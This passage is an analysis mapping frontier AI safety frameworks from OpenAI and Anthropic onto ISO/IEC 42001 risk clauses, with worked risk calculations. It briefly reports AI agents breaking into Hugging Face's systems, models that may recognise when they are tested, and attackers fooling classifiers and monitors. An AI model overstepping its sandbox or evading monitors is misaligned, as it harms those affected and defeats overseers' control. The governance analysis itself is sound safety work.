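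Current frameworks supply some of the detail needed for risk criteria. OpenAI gives the size of the harm and dates several of its baselines, to 2021 for biology and to 2024 for self-improvement. However, its Frontier Governance Framework uses much lower harm figures for legal purposes, so a mapping has to record which definition a threshold relies on. Anthropic gives a baseline of 2023 and a comparison with COVID-19 for novel weapons, but it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deliberately adopts no statutory definition. None of Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's six levels includes a numerical likelihood of harm, and Google's rule for accepting risk lists the relevant considerations but gives no values for them.

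### Grading the match

Clause 6.1.1 requires a developer to have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and an auditor could record a nonconformity if it had none. Capability thresholds can serve as these criteria, but the standard does not require them. A developer could replace them all with a risk matrix, a numerical limit or a written rule and still conform.

| Element | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade |
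|---|---|---|
| A criterion for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk | Clause 6.1.1 | Required |
| Capability thresholds as the form of that criterion | Clause 6.1.1 leaves the form to the organisation | Accommodated |
| The values within a threshold, such as Anthropic's factor of 5 or OpenAI's fifth of the time | Clause 6.1.1 sets no values | Accommodated |
| OpenAI's five tests for tracking a capability | Clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 cover determining and assessing risks but prescribe no such tests | Accommodated |
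| A numerical risk tolerance, as Campos and colleagues propose | Clause 6.1.1 permits one; clause 6.1.2 calls for likelihood "where applicable" | Accommodated |

Auditors need to take care with the first row, because a threshold alone is enough to judge only models that fall below it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer needs a second criterion for the remaining risk. Current frameworks word this criterion as "sufficiently minimize", "significantly more likely" or "an acceptable level". An auditor can accept such phrases, but should ask how the developer has applied them to a particular model and whether two of the company's assessors would reach the same answer.

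## Capability evaluations and the clauses on risk and impact assessment

A developer that has set its risk criteria needs an assessment to hold against them. Clause 6.1.2 governs how it produces one. In the wording of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an adoption identical to the international text, the organisation must define a process with these steps:

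1. Identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives".
2. Assess what would happen to the organisation, to individuals and to societies if each risk materialised.
3. Assess the realistic likelihood of each risk, where applicable.
4. Determine the level of each risk.
5. Compare the results with the risk criteria.
6. Rank the assessed risks for treatment.

The organisation must also design the process so that repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments and keep the results. A developer therefore needs a written method and a record of each time it is used, and an auditor could record a nonconformity if either is missing.

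### Choosing which risks to assess

The first step starts from the organisation's own objectives, so a developer whose objectives mentioned only reliability and growth could complete it without considering biological weapons. That omission would be hard to defend, because the second step covers harm to individuals and societies, and clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, requires the organisation to examine "foreseeable misuse" and consider the result in its risk assessment. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model helps people grow pathogens would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

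The frameworks are more specific about which risks to look for. To identify candidate risks, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the US government. It applies its five tests to the candidates and writes a threat model (an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm) for each category it tracks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews and approves these threat models. Anthropic must state in each Risk Report how it chose its threat models, and must cover at least those behind its four thresholds. Google starts with foreseeable routes to severe harm and works backward.

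The standard is broader than the frameworks in one respect, because clause 6.1.1 ties risks to the context in which a system operates. Ziosi and colleagues observe in *Open Problems* that many company frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and give less systematic attention to how the developer configures it, who can access it and which tools it can use. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is a partial exception, since it depends on how heavily people rely on the system and what the system can access.

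### What an evaluation supplies

Under OpenAI's framework, testers try to measure the full ability that the attacker in its threat model could extract from a model. They use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testers should also try fine-tuning it, because an attacker could.

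The tests come in two forms. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for them in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" check those findings with slower methods, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies with human participants. The evaluations for biological threats cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI compiles the automated results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

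An evaluation contributes mainly to the second step of clause 6.1.2. It helps establish which harms have become possible and for whom, while the threat model supplies their severity. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. A developer that compares a test result directly with its risk criteria will therefore tend to understate the risk unless it adds a margin.

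### From a test score to a level of risk

Evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", as Ziosi and colleagues put it, and guidance on using them in a wider risk model is still limited. Their paper describes a scenario in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses and write malware and phishing messages for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms.

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the gang reaches a suitable employee (a 50% chance), the employee opens the message (10%) and the malware gets past the firm's defences (20%). The chance of success is:

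0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

A coding evaluation is relevant only to the malware. If the developer concludes from it that the model would raise the last figure to 40%, its estimate of the chance of a successful attack doubles to 2%. But the model may also write more convincing messages. If 30% of employees open them, the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%. The developer's estimate of 2% would be too low by a factor of three, even though its coding evaluation was accurate.

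Researchers have begun to build such chains systematically. Ziosi and colleagues cite a method that splits a scenario into steps, as the method proposed by Campos and colleagues does. It also sets a baseline without AI, uses benchmarks as proxies for the steps and combines the estimates statistically. Its developers have applied it to nine cybersecurity risks. Where data are lacking, experts may have to supply the estimates, but little research has examined how best to use expert judgement for frontier AI.

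A developer would have to determine a level of risk and rank the results even if it argued, as the wording of clause 6.1.2 allows, that likelihood isn't "applicable" when the evidence is this thin. If it considered consequences alone, every catastrophic risk would rank at or near the top, however remote. A rough likelihood scale with written definitions of terms such as "unlikely" is easier to defend. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice accepts qualitative estimates. They also warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

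Anthropic states on its policy page that Risk Reports ["quantify risk across all our deployed models"], but the policy itself requires reasoning and conclusions about the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and does not require a number. A carefully argued qualitative conclusion could satisfy both the policy and clause 6.1.2, so a mapping should not record a numerical estimate as one of Anthropic's commitments.

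The last two steps are comparison and ranking. Developers compare results with the thresholds in their frameworks and, for models above a threshold, judge the remaining risk. Ranking is less developed. OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater, and Anthropic tests for automated AI research before automation in other fields, partly because it is easier to assess. Both choices determine what to test first, whereas clause 6.1.2 calls for ranking risks already assessed by how urgently they need treatment. A developer seeking certification would probably have to add this ranking.

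### Keeping results comparable when tests change

Developers change their tests often, for good reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, because such specifics can become outdated.

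Small changes in test method can have large effects on results. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, and attempts are independent, a single-attempt test gives a success rate of 10%. If testers later allow ten attempts and count any success, the rate for the same model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ziosi and colleagues report that results also depend on prompts, tools and computing power at the time of use, which complicates comparisons between models and over time.

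Clause 6.1.2's requirements that results be valid and comparable can conflict. Keeping an old test makes results comparable, but once every new model scores close to full marks, the test is no longer a valid measure of dangerous ability. A harder test restores validity, but its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

The clause applies to the results of risk assessments, though, and a developer can change its tests and still keep those results comparable. It can run an older model through the new test alongside the new model. In the example above, this would show that the jump from 10% to 65% came from the extra attempts. It can also record the settings for every test and draw its conclusions about the same threat models each time. An auditor has no basis for requiring that a benchmark never change, but could fairly object if a developer could not tell whether a change in results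 came from the model or the method.

Developers can change their thresholds as well as their tests. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated R&D in April and July 2026 and its threshold for novel weapons in May. A finding of "not crossed" may refer to different thresholds in reports from before and after a revision, so each assessment should identify which version of the policy it used.

### An impact assessment for a model with many uses

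Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate process for assessing the consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take into account the applicable jurisdictions and the technical and societal context "where the AI system is deployed". The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment.

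Annex B suggests topics for an impact assessment, including fairness, accessibility, human rights, employment, elections, national security and greenhouse gas emissions. It covers benefits as well as harms. A frontier framework covers only a small part of this because it deals with the most severe harms. Anthropic notes that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and a developer would have to include similar material in the assessment.

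The clause is fairly easy to apply for a company that uses AI for a known purpose. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes how StackAware, a small company and OpenAI customer, prepared for certification. StackAware used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe speech. In its impact assessment, the company noted that transcription could improve public access to the written record of trials, and that malicious users could spread misinformation if they got past OpenAI's safeguards. It also considered the water consumed in training large models and the possible loss of whole occupations, which it weighed against its own shortage of staff.

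OpenAI, as the supplier, can't describe the use so narrowly. The same general-purpose model may help one customer write software and another answer patients' questions, in countries with different laws. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often assess frontier models early in the life cycle, whereas many harms emerge only after other companies build them into products. The standard's categories also become less distinct, since one company may both develop a model and provide the services that run on it.

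Under a note to clause 6.1.1 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, organisations can determine uses for "each AI system or groupings of AI systems". A developer could treat each way of accessing its model as a group: the chat product, the API, fine-tuning and use by its own staff. For each group, it would describe the main types of use instead of one intended use, based on its usage rules and data about what customers do. It could take the most severe misuse from its threat models, then add less severe harms such as fraud and harassment. It would also state where it offers the service for each group, who could benefit or be harmed, and which failures it can predict.

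Only the customer can answer some assessment questions. For example, a hospital that uses the model to sort emergency patients has information about its staffing and procedures that the model developer lacks. The developer should state in the model-level assessment which questions it leaves to customers and what information they will need. In the management system, this fits naturally under Control A.10.2, which covers dividing responsibilities between an organisation and its partners, suppliers and customers.

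A broad group such as "writing software" includes both a student's exercise and the control system of a power station, so the developer should separate uses whose consequences differ sharply. It should also update the assessment with incident reports and usage data after release. With these changes, an assessment of the model can meet clause 6.1.4, although it will remain less precise than StackAware's.

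### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Of the documents the frameworks call for, Anthropic's Risk Report comes closest to a complete risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must include the following:

- the threat models and the criteria for choosing them;
- evaluations of each model's capabilities and alignment, with results and other relevant evidence;
- the safeguards in place and how well they work;
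- the risk that remains for each threat model, and an overall assessment;
- an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and why;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks in future;
- a review of earlier reports and decisions, including changes in safeguards, missed roadmap goals and internal deployments that took place between reports.

Internal experts make the assessments and draft the report, and colleagues then look for gaps and weaknesses in method. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". An assessment under clause 6.1.2 also relies largely on self-reporting, because the organisation carries it out itself.

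The report also covers material that belongs under the clause on risk treatment, not clause 6.1.2, because it assesses the risk left after safeguards. A developer could use one document for both clauses, but it should separate the evidence about the model's abilities from the evidence about the safeguards. Otherwise, if a safeguard fails, it is hard to tell how much it had been reducing the risk.

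The cycle of three to six months produces two to four reports a year. Each covers all models publicly deployed on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that it would not have to add very recent developments to a report at short notice. Each report also covers internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

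A model can be available for months before a report has to cover it. Suppose Anthropic releases a model on 5 February 2027 that is only slightly better than its predecessors, then publishes a report on 1 March with a coverage date of 30 January. That report need not include the model, and the next is due by 1 September, almost seven months after the release. If Anthropic withdrew the model before the next coverage date, neither report would have to cover it. The model would still have a system card, a document on its testing and safety, which Anthropic publishes with new releases.

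Anthropic must publish an analysis outside the regular cycle in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D. In the second case, it has 30 days from that determination, rather than from deployment, so a slow determination would delay the analysis.

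### When to assess again

Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". The organisation chooses the interval and decides which changes are significant. NIST's crosswalk maps the task of setting review frequency to clauses 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, but none of these clauses specifies a number.

The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether an organisation may use only one kind of trigger. The safer reading is that it needs to use both. Clause 8.1 separately requires the organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones, which would be difficult without reassessing the risks.

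Clause 8.4 sets nearly the same rule for impact assessments as clause 8.2 does for risk assessments, but it covers changes that "are proposed to occur" and omits those that occur without being proposed. If users discovered an unexpected ability in a released model, clause 8.2 would require a new risk assessment, but clause 8.4, read literally, would not require a new impact assessment before the next planned date. A developer can close this gap by applying clause 8.2's triggers to both assessments.

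| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Risk Report every three to six months | Reviews its tracked categories "periodically", with no stated interval |
| New public model | Off-cycle analysis if significantly more capable than all models already analysed | Evaluations before external deployment of every frontier model |
| New internal model | Analysis within 30 days of determining that it could pose significantly greater risks | Evaluations for agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier; earlier checkpoints if forecasts suggest severe risk during development |
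| New access or features for an existing model | No off-cycle trigger; the next report covers noteworthy changes in safeguards | New assessment if the change makes existing reports no longer reasonably applicable |

Anthropic's rules fit the "planned intervals" in clause 8.2 well, and OpenAI's fit the "significant changes". To meet the first part of the clause comfortably, OpenAI would need to replace "periodically" with an actual schedule. Anthropic would need an internal trigger for a new assessment when it makes changes such as opening a model to fine-tuning, which can raise the risk without a new model. Anthropic's published rules set out when it will release an analysis, but it may well assess risks more often. Clause 8.2 concerns the assessment and its record, so an auditor should ask for the internal records.

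A shorter interval between assessments isn't always better. Anthropic's earlier policy called for comprehensive assessments at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the trigger to a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Version 3.4 of the policy contains no trigger based on computing power.

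The standard requires a developer to perform an assessment but leaves the choice of evidence and timetable to the developer. This is the main distinction in grading these elements.

| Element | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks and assessing their consequences | Clause 6.1.2 c) and d) | Required |
| Threat models as the method of identifying risks | Clause 6.1.2 prescribes no method | Accommodated |
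| Capability evaluations as evidence | Clause 6.1.2 names no tests; control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation | Accommodated |
| An estimate of likelihood | Clause 6.1.2 d) | Required where applicable |
| A level for each risk, comparison with criteria and a ranking for treatment | Clause 6.1.2 d) and e) | Required |
| A process that can produce comparable results | Clause 6.1.2 b) | Required |
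| Weighing risks against benefits, as in Anthropic's Risk Reports | Clause 6.1.1 leaves the basis for accepting a risk to the organisation | Accommodated |
| An impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse | Clause 6.1.4 | Required |
| Repeating both assessments | Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 | Required |
| Anthropic's three-to-six-month cycle and 30-day limits; OpenAI's deployment triggers | Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 set no values | Accommodated |

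## Required safeguards and the clause on risk treatment

After a developer has assessed and ranked its risks, it has to decide what to do about them. Clause 6.1.3 requires a defined process for this, which ISO/IEC divides into seven steps:

1. Choose treatment options, taking the results of the risk assessment into account.
2. Determine all the controls needed to carry out those options, and compare them with Annex A to verify that none is missing.
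3. Consider the Annex A controls that are relevant to the chosen options.
4. Identify any necessary controls that Annex A lacks.
5. Consider the guidance in Annex B on putting the controls into practice.
6. Write the statement of applicability, with reasons for including and excluding controls.
7. Write a risk treatment plan.

Designated management must then approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

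Annex A is only a check for gaps, so a company that starts by ticking off its 38 controls reverses the process. The resulting safeguards would also be limited for a frontier developer, since no control in the annex mentions weapons, stolen model weights or jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards).

Clause 6.1.3 does not list the risk treatment options. StackAware, the small OpenAI customer discussed above, used the traditional four: accept, avoid, transfer and mitigate. Schellman, which certified the company, gives an example of each. StackAware accepted the risk of data leaking between OpenAI's customers because it lacked the leverage to negotiate a separate system. It avoided the risk of model collapse, a decline caused by training on AI-generated material, by not training such models itself. It transferred some of the risk of copyright litigation to OpenAI through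 the indemnity terms, and it mitigated the risk of leaking sensitive information by opting out of having suppliers train on its data.

A frontier developer has the same options, but transferring risk does little against a catastrophe, because an insurer can take over the developer's liability for an attack without preventing any deaths. Avoidance can mean not training or not releasing a model. Most measures in the frameworks are forms of mitigation.

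### The safeguards in the frameworks

Anthropic calls the safeguards for its threshold on non-novel weapons "ASL-3 protections", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level. It commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. It uses red-teaming, threat intelligence and bug bounties (payments for reported weaknesses) to judge how easily attackers could jailbreak the model.

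The security controls guard against theft of the weights, among other things, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. It reasoned that the weapons threat comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to that.

The policy sets out further measures for the higher thresholds. For novel weapons, Anthropic will extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and will give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats early. For misaligned AI, it will describe its models' capabilities and propensities, and its own monitoring, in its Risk Reports. The list for automated R&D is the longest:

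- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development activities, which AI systems search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models;
- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, drawing on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings;
- internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in the bug bounty together;
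- Risk Reports on all of this, with external review.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met its red-teaming goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of the 1 January 2027 target. The company had built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

OpenAI chooses safeguards by working through the plausible ways in which severe harm could come about in a given deployment. For each one it identifies safeguards, a method of measuring how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard has to reach. Against malicious users, it can rely on one or more of three claims: that they can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model there are five possible claims:

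- The model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions effectively.
- It lacks the permissions or connections it would need.

OpenAI gives examples of safeguards under these claims, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, checking users' identities and requiring human approval of an agent's actions, but says they are not a definitive checklist. It uses firmer wording for security, saying that for models with High capability it "will require" practices such as layered defences, strictly limited access, security staff on call around the clock and regular independent audits.

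The safeguards also depend on the category. High biological or chemical capability requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. High cyber capability requires both, plus safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, while High self-improvement capability requires only the security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards. But OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response if a model that is High in any category can also act autonomously for long periods.

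OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now combines four layers of safeguards: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. The post also confirms that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

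### The nearest controls in Annex A

Annex A covers governance, data, documentation and the life cycle of AI systems in general terms, so most frontier safeguards are related to one of its controls, but few have an equivalent there.

| Safeguard | Nearest Annex A control | Additional control needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block help with weapons | A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Yes; A.6.2.6 covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support in general |
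| Identity checks and exemptions for trusted users | A.10.4, customers | Yes; A.10.4 concerns customers' needs and expectations, not whether to trust them |
| Red-teaming and alignment assessments | A.6.2.4, verification and validation | No, if the developer specifies them as validation measures |
| Bug bounties | A.8.3, external reporting | Yes; A.8.3 covers a channel for reporting adverse impacts, not payment for finding weaknesses |
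| Protection of model weights | A.4.5, system and computing resources | Yes; A.4.5 covers only documentation of those resources |
| Filtering of training data | A.7.6, data preparation | No, if the developer's criteria for preparing data include it |
| Logs of AI development, searched by AI | A.6.2.8, event logs | Yes, for the search; A.6.2.8 covers the logging |
| Sandboxes and limited permissions | A.6.1.3, responsible design and development processes | Yes; A.6.1.3 prescribes no form of isolation |
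| Human approval of an agent's actions | A.9.2, processes for responsible use | Yes for customers' agents; A.9.2 covers the organisation's own use |

Annex B mentions model stealing as one of the security threats specific to AI, but only in its guidance on A.6.2.6. A note to clause 6.1.3 is a better basis for securing model weights, since it allows a developer to design additional controls itself "or take them from existing sources". ISO 27001 is the obvious source, and OpenAI already aligns its security programme with it.

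A developer could instead interpret the existing controls broadly, for instance by describing its classifiers under A.6.2.6. It would conform to the standard, but its statement of applicability would have a single row for both routine performance monitoring and a defence against biological weapons. If the developer weakened the classifiers, the row would still be marked "included". StackAware kept its extra safeguard separate, applying all the Annex A controls and adding a policy that invited ethical hackers to report flaws.

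Some of the measures in Anthropic's list are not yet controls. A research project on security doesn't modify any risk until it produces something the company uses, so it fits better among the AI objectives under clause 6.2. Recommendations to policymakers are harder to place, because advice on detecting outbreaks earlier, for example, would reduce the risk only if a government acted on it.

### How much the safeguards have to block

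In the invented example used for the thresholds, an unguarded model added 0.009 successful biological attacks a year, against a limit of 0.0002. Suppose the developer's safeguards block 95% of the added successes. The residual risk is:

0.009 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.00045

This is more than twice the limit. If the safeguards block 98%, the residual risk is:

0.009 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.00018

This meets the limit. The break-even point is 1 − 0.0002 ÷ 0.009, or about 97.8%, and the developer could adopt that figure in advance as its efficacy threshold.

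A combination of weaker safeguards can stop 98% of the added successes. If classifiers stop 80% and monitoring catches 90% of the rest, only 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, get through. However, monitoring must achieve that 90% on the cases the classifiers missed, and an attacker skilled enough to fool the classifiers may often fool the monitors too. If monitoring catches only half of those cases, 10% get through and the residual risk is 0.0009, or 4.5 times the limit.

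Developers would also find it difficult to show by testing that safeguards block 98% of attempts rather than 95%. If red-teamers succeed in 2 attempts out of 100, the observed block rate is 98%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if no attempt succeeded, the developer would need about 135 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below the break-even point. Real attackers also adapt and share what they find, so their attempts are not independent and do not closely resemble the red team's.

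Sharing matters most when a jailbreak disables the safeguards completely. If the added risk is spread evenly over the year, safeguards that otherwise block 98% can fail completely for only about 20 hours a year before the total exceeds the limit. OpenAI suggests the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak as one measure of efficacy, and in this example that time would matter as much as the blocking rate.

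### A sample statement of applicability

The standard does not prescribe a layout for the statement of applicability. For the developer in the example, part of it might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Included | The risk assessment found that jailbreaks could give novices help with biological weapons; red-teaming tests the safeguards before release |
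| A.8.3, external reporting | Included | People outside the company may notice harm or weaknesses that staff miss |
| Additional: classifiers for biological weapons | Included | Together with monitoring, they must block at least 97.8% of added successes to meet the risk limit |
| Additional: protection of model weights, from the ISO 27001 programme | Included | A thief could run the model without the classifiers |
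| Additional: human approval of agent actions | Included for coding agents; excluded for the transcription model | The transcription model can't use tools or take actions, so the risk assessment shows no need |

In the last row, the developer uses a note to clause 6.1.3 that lets it justify excluding a control either in general or for specific AI systems. It can cite its risk assessment or the lack of an external requirement for the control. An auditor can reject a justification that contradicts the risk assessment. For example, if the transcription model later gained access to email, the reason for excluding human approval would no longer hold.

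The justifications show why the developer needs a control but not how well it works. Clause 6.1.3 does not require the statement of applicability to include an efficacy figure or the risk that each control addresses. However, under a note to the definition of that term, all identified risks and their controls "shall be reflected" in the statement, which is unusually strong wording for a note. A developer would be sensible to list the risks beside the controls, whether or not an auditor could insist on it.

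Clause 6.1.3 requires a developer to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so it does not have to publish the full list. It could tell customers that it screens for biological weapons and keep the detection rules confidential.

### When a treatment fails

Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to implement its risk treatment plan and verify that the plan is effective. If a treatment option is ineffective, the organisation must review and revalidate it through the process in clause 6.1.3 and update the plan. It must also treat any new risks identified in its assessments and keep records of the results of all treatments. The clause sets no deadline and does not specify what the organisation should do with the model in the meantime.

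OpenAI's framework has a similar rule. If the company finds reasonable evidence that safeguards "are not working as expected", it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group can use a fast-track procedure for risks that develop rapidly. Anthropic commits to either keeping its practices in line with the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or tracking noteworthy deviations and reporting them, generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Reporting a deviation months later would not by itself satisfy clause 8.3, which requires the developer to revise a treatment that has failed.

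After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It put frontier training behind virtual machines and network barriers, and now has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It also extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. An auditor applying clause 8.3 would look for records linking these changes to the failure, including an updated risk treatment plan and evidence that the new safeguards work.

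Risk treatment also takes resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Clause 5.1 requires top management to make the necessary resources available, so a plan that relied on such monitoring without the budget to run it would be open to challenge under that clause too.

### Accepting what remains

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Safeguards Report for the proposed deployment. The report describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route and how effective they are, the residual risk, and the limitations of the information. The group can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose alternatives. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides whether to accept the residual risk. They can decide without the group's participation, though the board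 can reverse the decision.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the Risk Report. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Clause 6.1.3 does not require a higher level of approval, however large the risk.

The clause also does not expressly require residual risk to meet the organisation's own criteria before management accepts it. In the example, if management accepted a risk of 0.00045 while its limit was still 0.0002, an auditor would have good grounds to object, because the decision would ignore the criteria that clause 6.1.1 requires. But the standard has no rule against revising a criterion after the results are known, so management could first raise the limit to 0.0005, record its reasons and then accept the risk.

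### Fixing safeguards before or after

A framework can make that kind of adjustment harder by stating, before a model exists, which safeguards it will need or what the developer will have to show. Clause 6.1.3 requires a risk treatment process in advance, but the developer chooses the treatments after the risk assessment, when it may already have paid for the training and promised the model to customers.

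Choosing safeguards later does have an advantage, because the developer knows more about the model and its attackers by then. A list written two years earlier may require an obsolete filter and omit monitoring that turns out to matter. The standard also allows a developer to commit early. For example, the developer can write "no release until safeguards block 97.8% of added successes" into its treatment process, and releasing a model at 95% would then be a nonconformity.

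The frameworks specify less in advance than this contrast suggests. OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies no safeguards for Critical capability. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, yet in September 2026 it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and described the stronger safeguards in a separate post. For High capability, the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but leaves the choice of safeguards to each deployment. The critique of the 2025 framework argues that, without a stated level of assurance, this requirement "isn't much of a commitment".

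Anthropic specifies more for the threshold on non-novel weapons, where the ASL-3 protections are the minimum. Even there, it says the details may change as long as the measures remain equally robust, and an outsider would find it hard to verify that one set of classifiers is as robust as another.

### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic's early policies made training and deployment conditional on adequate safeguards and listed specific controls required for the AI Safety Levels. In October 2024, the company replaced many of the operational details with outcomes that the safeguards had to achieve. In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards, but for future capabilities it found a list "overly rigid" and prefers to define the argument that a developer should be able to make.

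The required argument gets harder to make at each higher threshold. For non-novel weapons, it has to cover individuals and small teams who use the developer's products or steal its model weights. For novel weapons, it has to cover well-resourced groups, and defending against them would probably require security around level 4 on the scale of the research organisation RAND. For automated R&D, it has to cover state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, including the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive also gives final approval to the Risk Report, so he would be judging an argument about the limits on his own power. Clause 6.1.3 does not require anyone independent to take part.

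These standards are part of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally, but it must discuss in each Risk Report, where relevant, whether it meets them.

Critics can fairly see this as a loosening. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

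A list of required safeguards makes an auditor's job easier. If a policy requires multi-factor authentication for everyone with access to the weights, the auditor can test a sample of accounts, and a second auditor should reach the same result. But a company can have every control on the list and still be unsafe, because the auditor checks only that the controls exist and operate.

A developer's argument about risk addresses whether its safeguards are enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight numbered claims to make its case about misaligned models. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", draw on experience with earlier models, on deliberately adversarial training processes, on how Anthropic trained the models in question, and on its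 alignment assessment. The stronger conclusion follows only if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent, and a single blind spot, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, could weaken several of them. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations.

Few management system auditors could settle such a question. They can check that the evidence exists and is current, that the safeguards named in the argument are operating, that the company recorded its reviewers' objections, and that the right people approved the result. Judging whether the conclusion is sound takes experts in AI safety, who may disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' views of what makes a good risk assessment can differ greatly, and suggests that standards bodies or auditors might enforce quality until governments do.

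A developer seeking certification can use both forms. It can start with the argument, identify every safeguard the argument depends on, and enter each one in the statement of applicability with the number of the claim it supports. If a classifier fails or the developer withdraws it, clause 8.3 requires the developer to revisit its treatment plan, and the claim numbers show which part of the safety argument it has to reconsider. OpenAI could do the same with the safety cases (structured arguments of this kind) that it has introduced since the Hugging Face incident.

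| Element | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A process for choosing treatments and controls, and a comparison with Annex A | Clause 6.1.3 a) to d) | Required |
| Particular safeguards, such as classifiers or weight security | Clause 6.1.3 d) allows additional controls | Accommodated |
| A statement of applicability and a treatment plan | Clause 6.1.3 f) and g) | Required |
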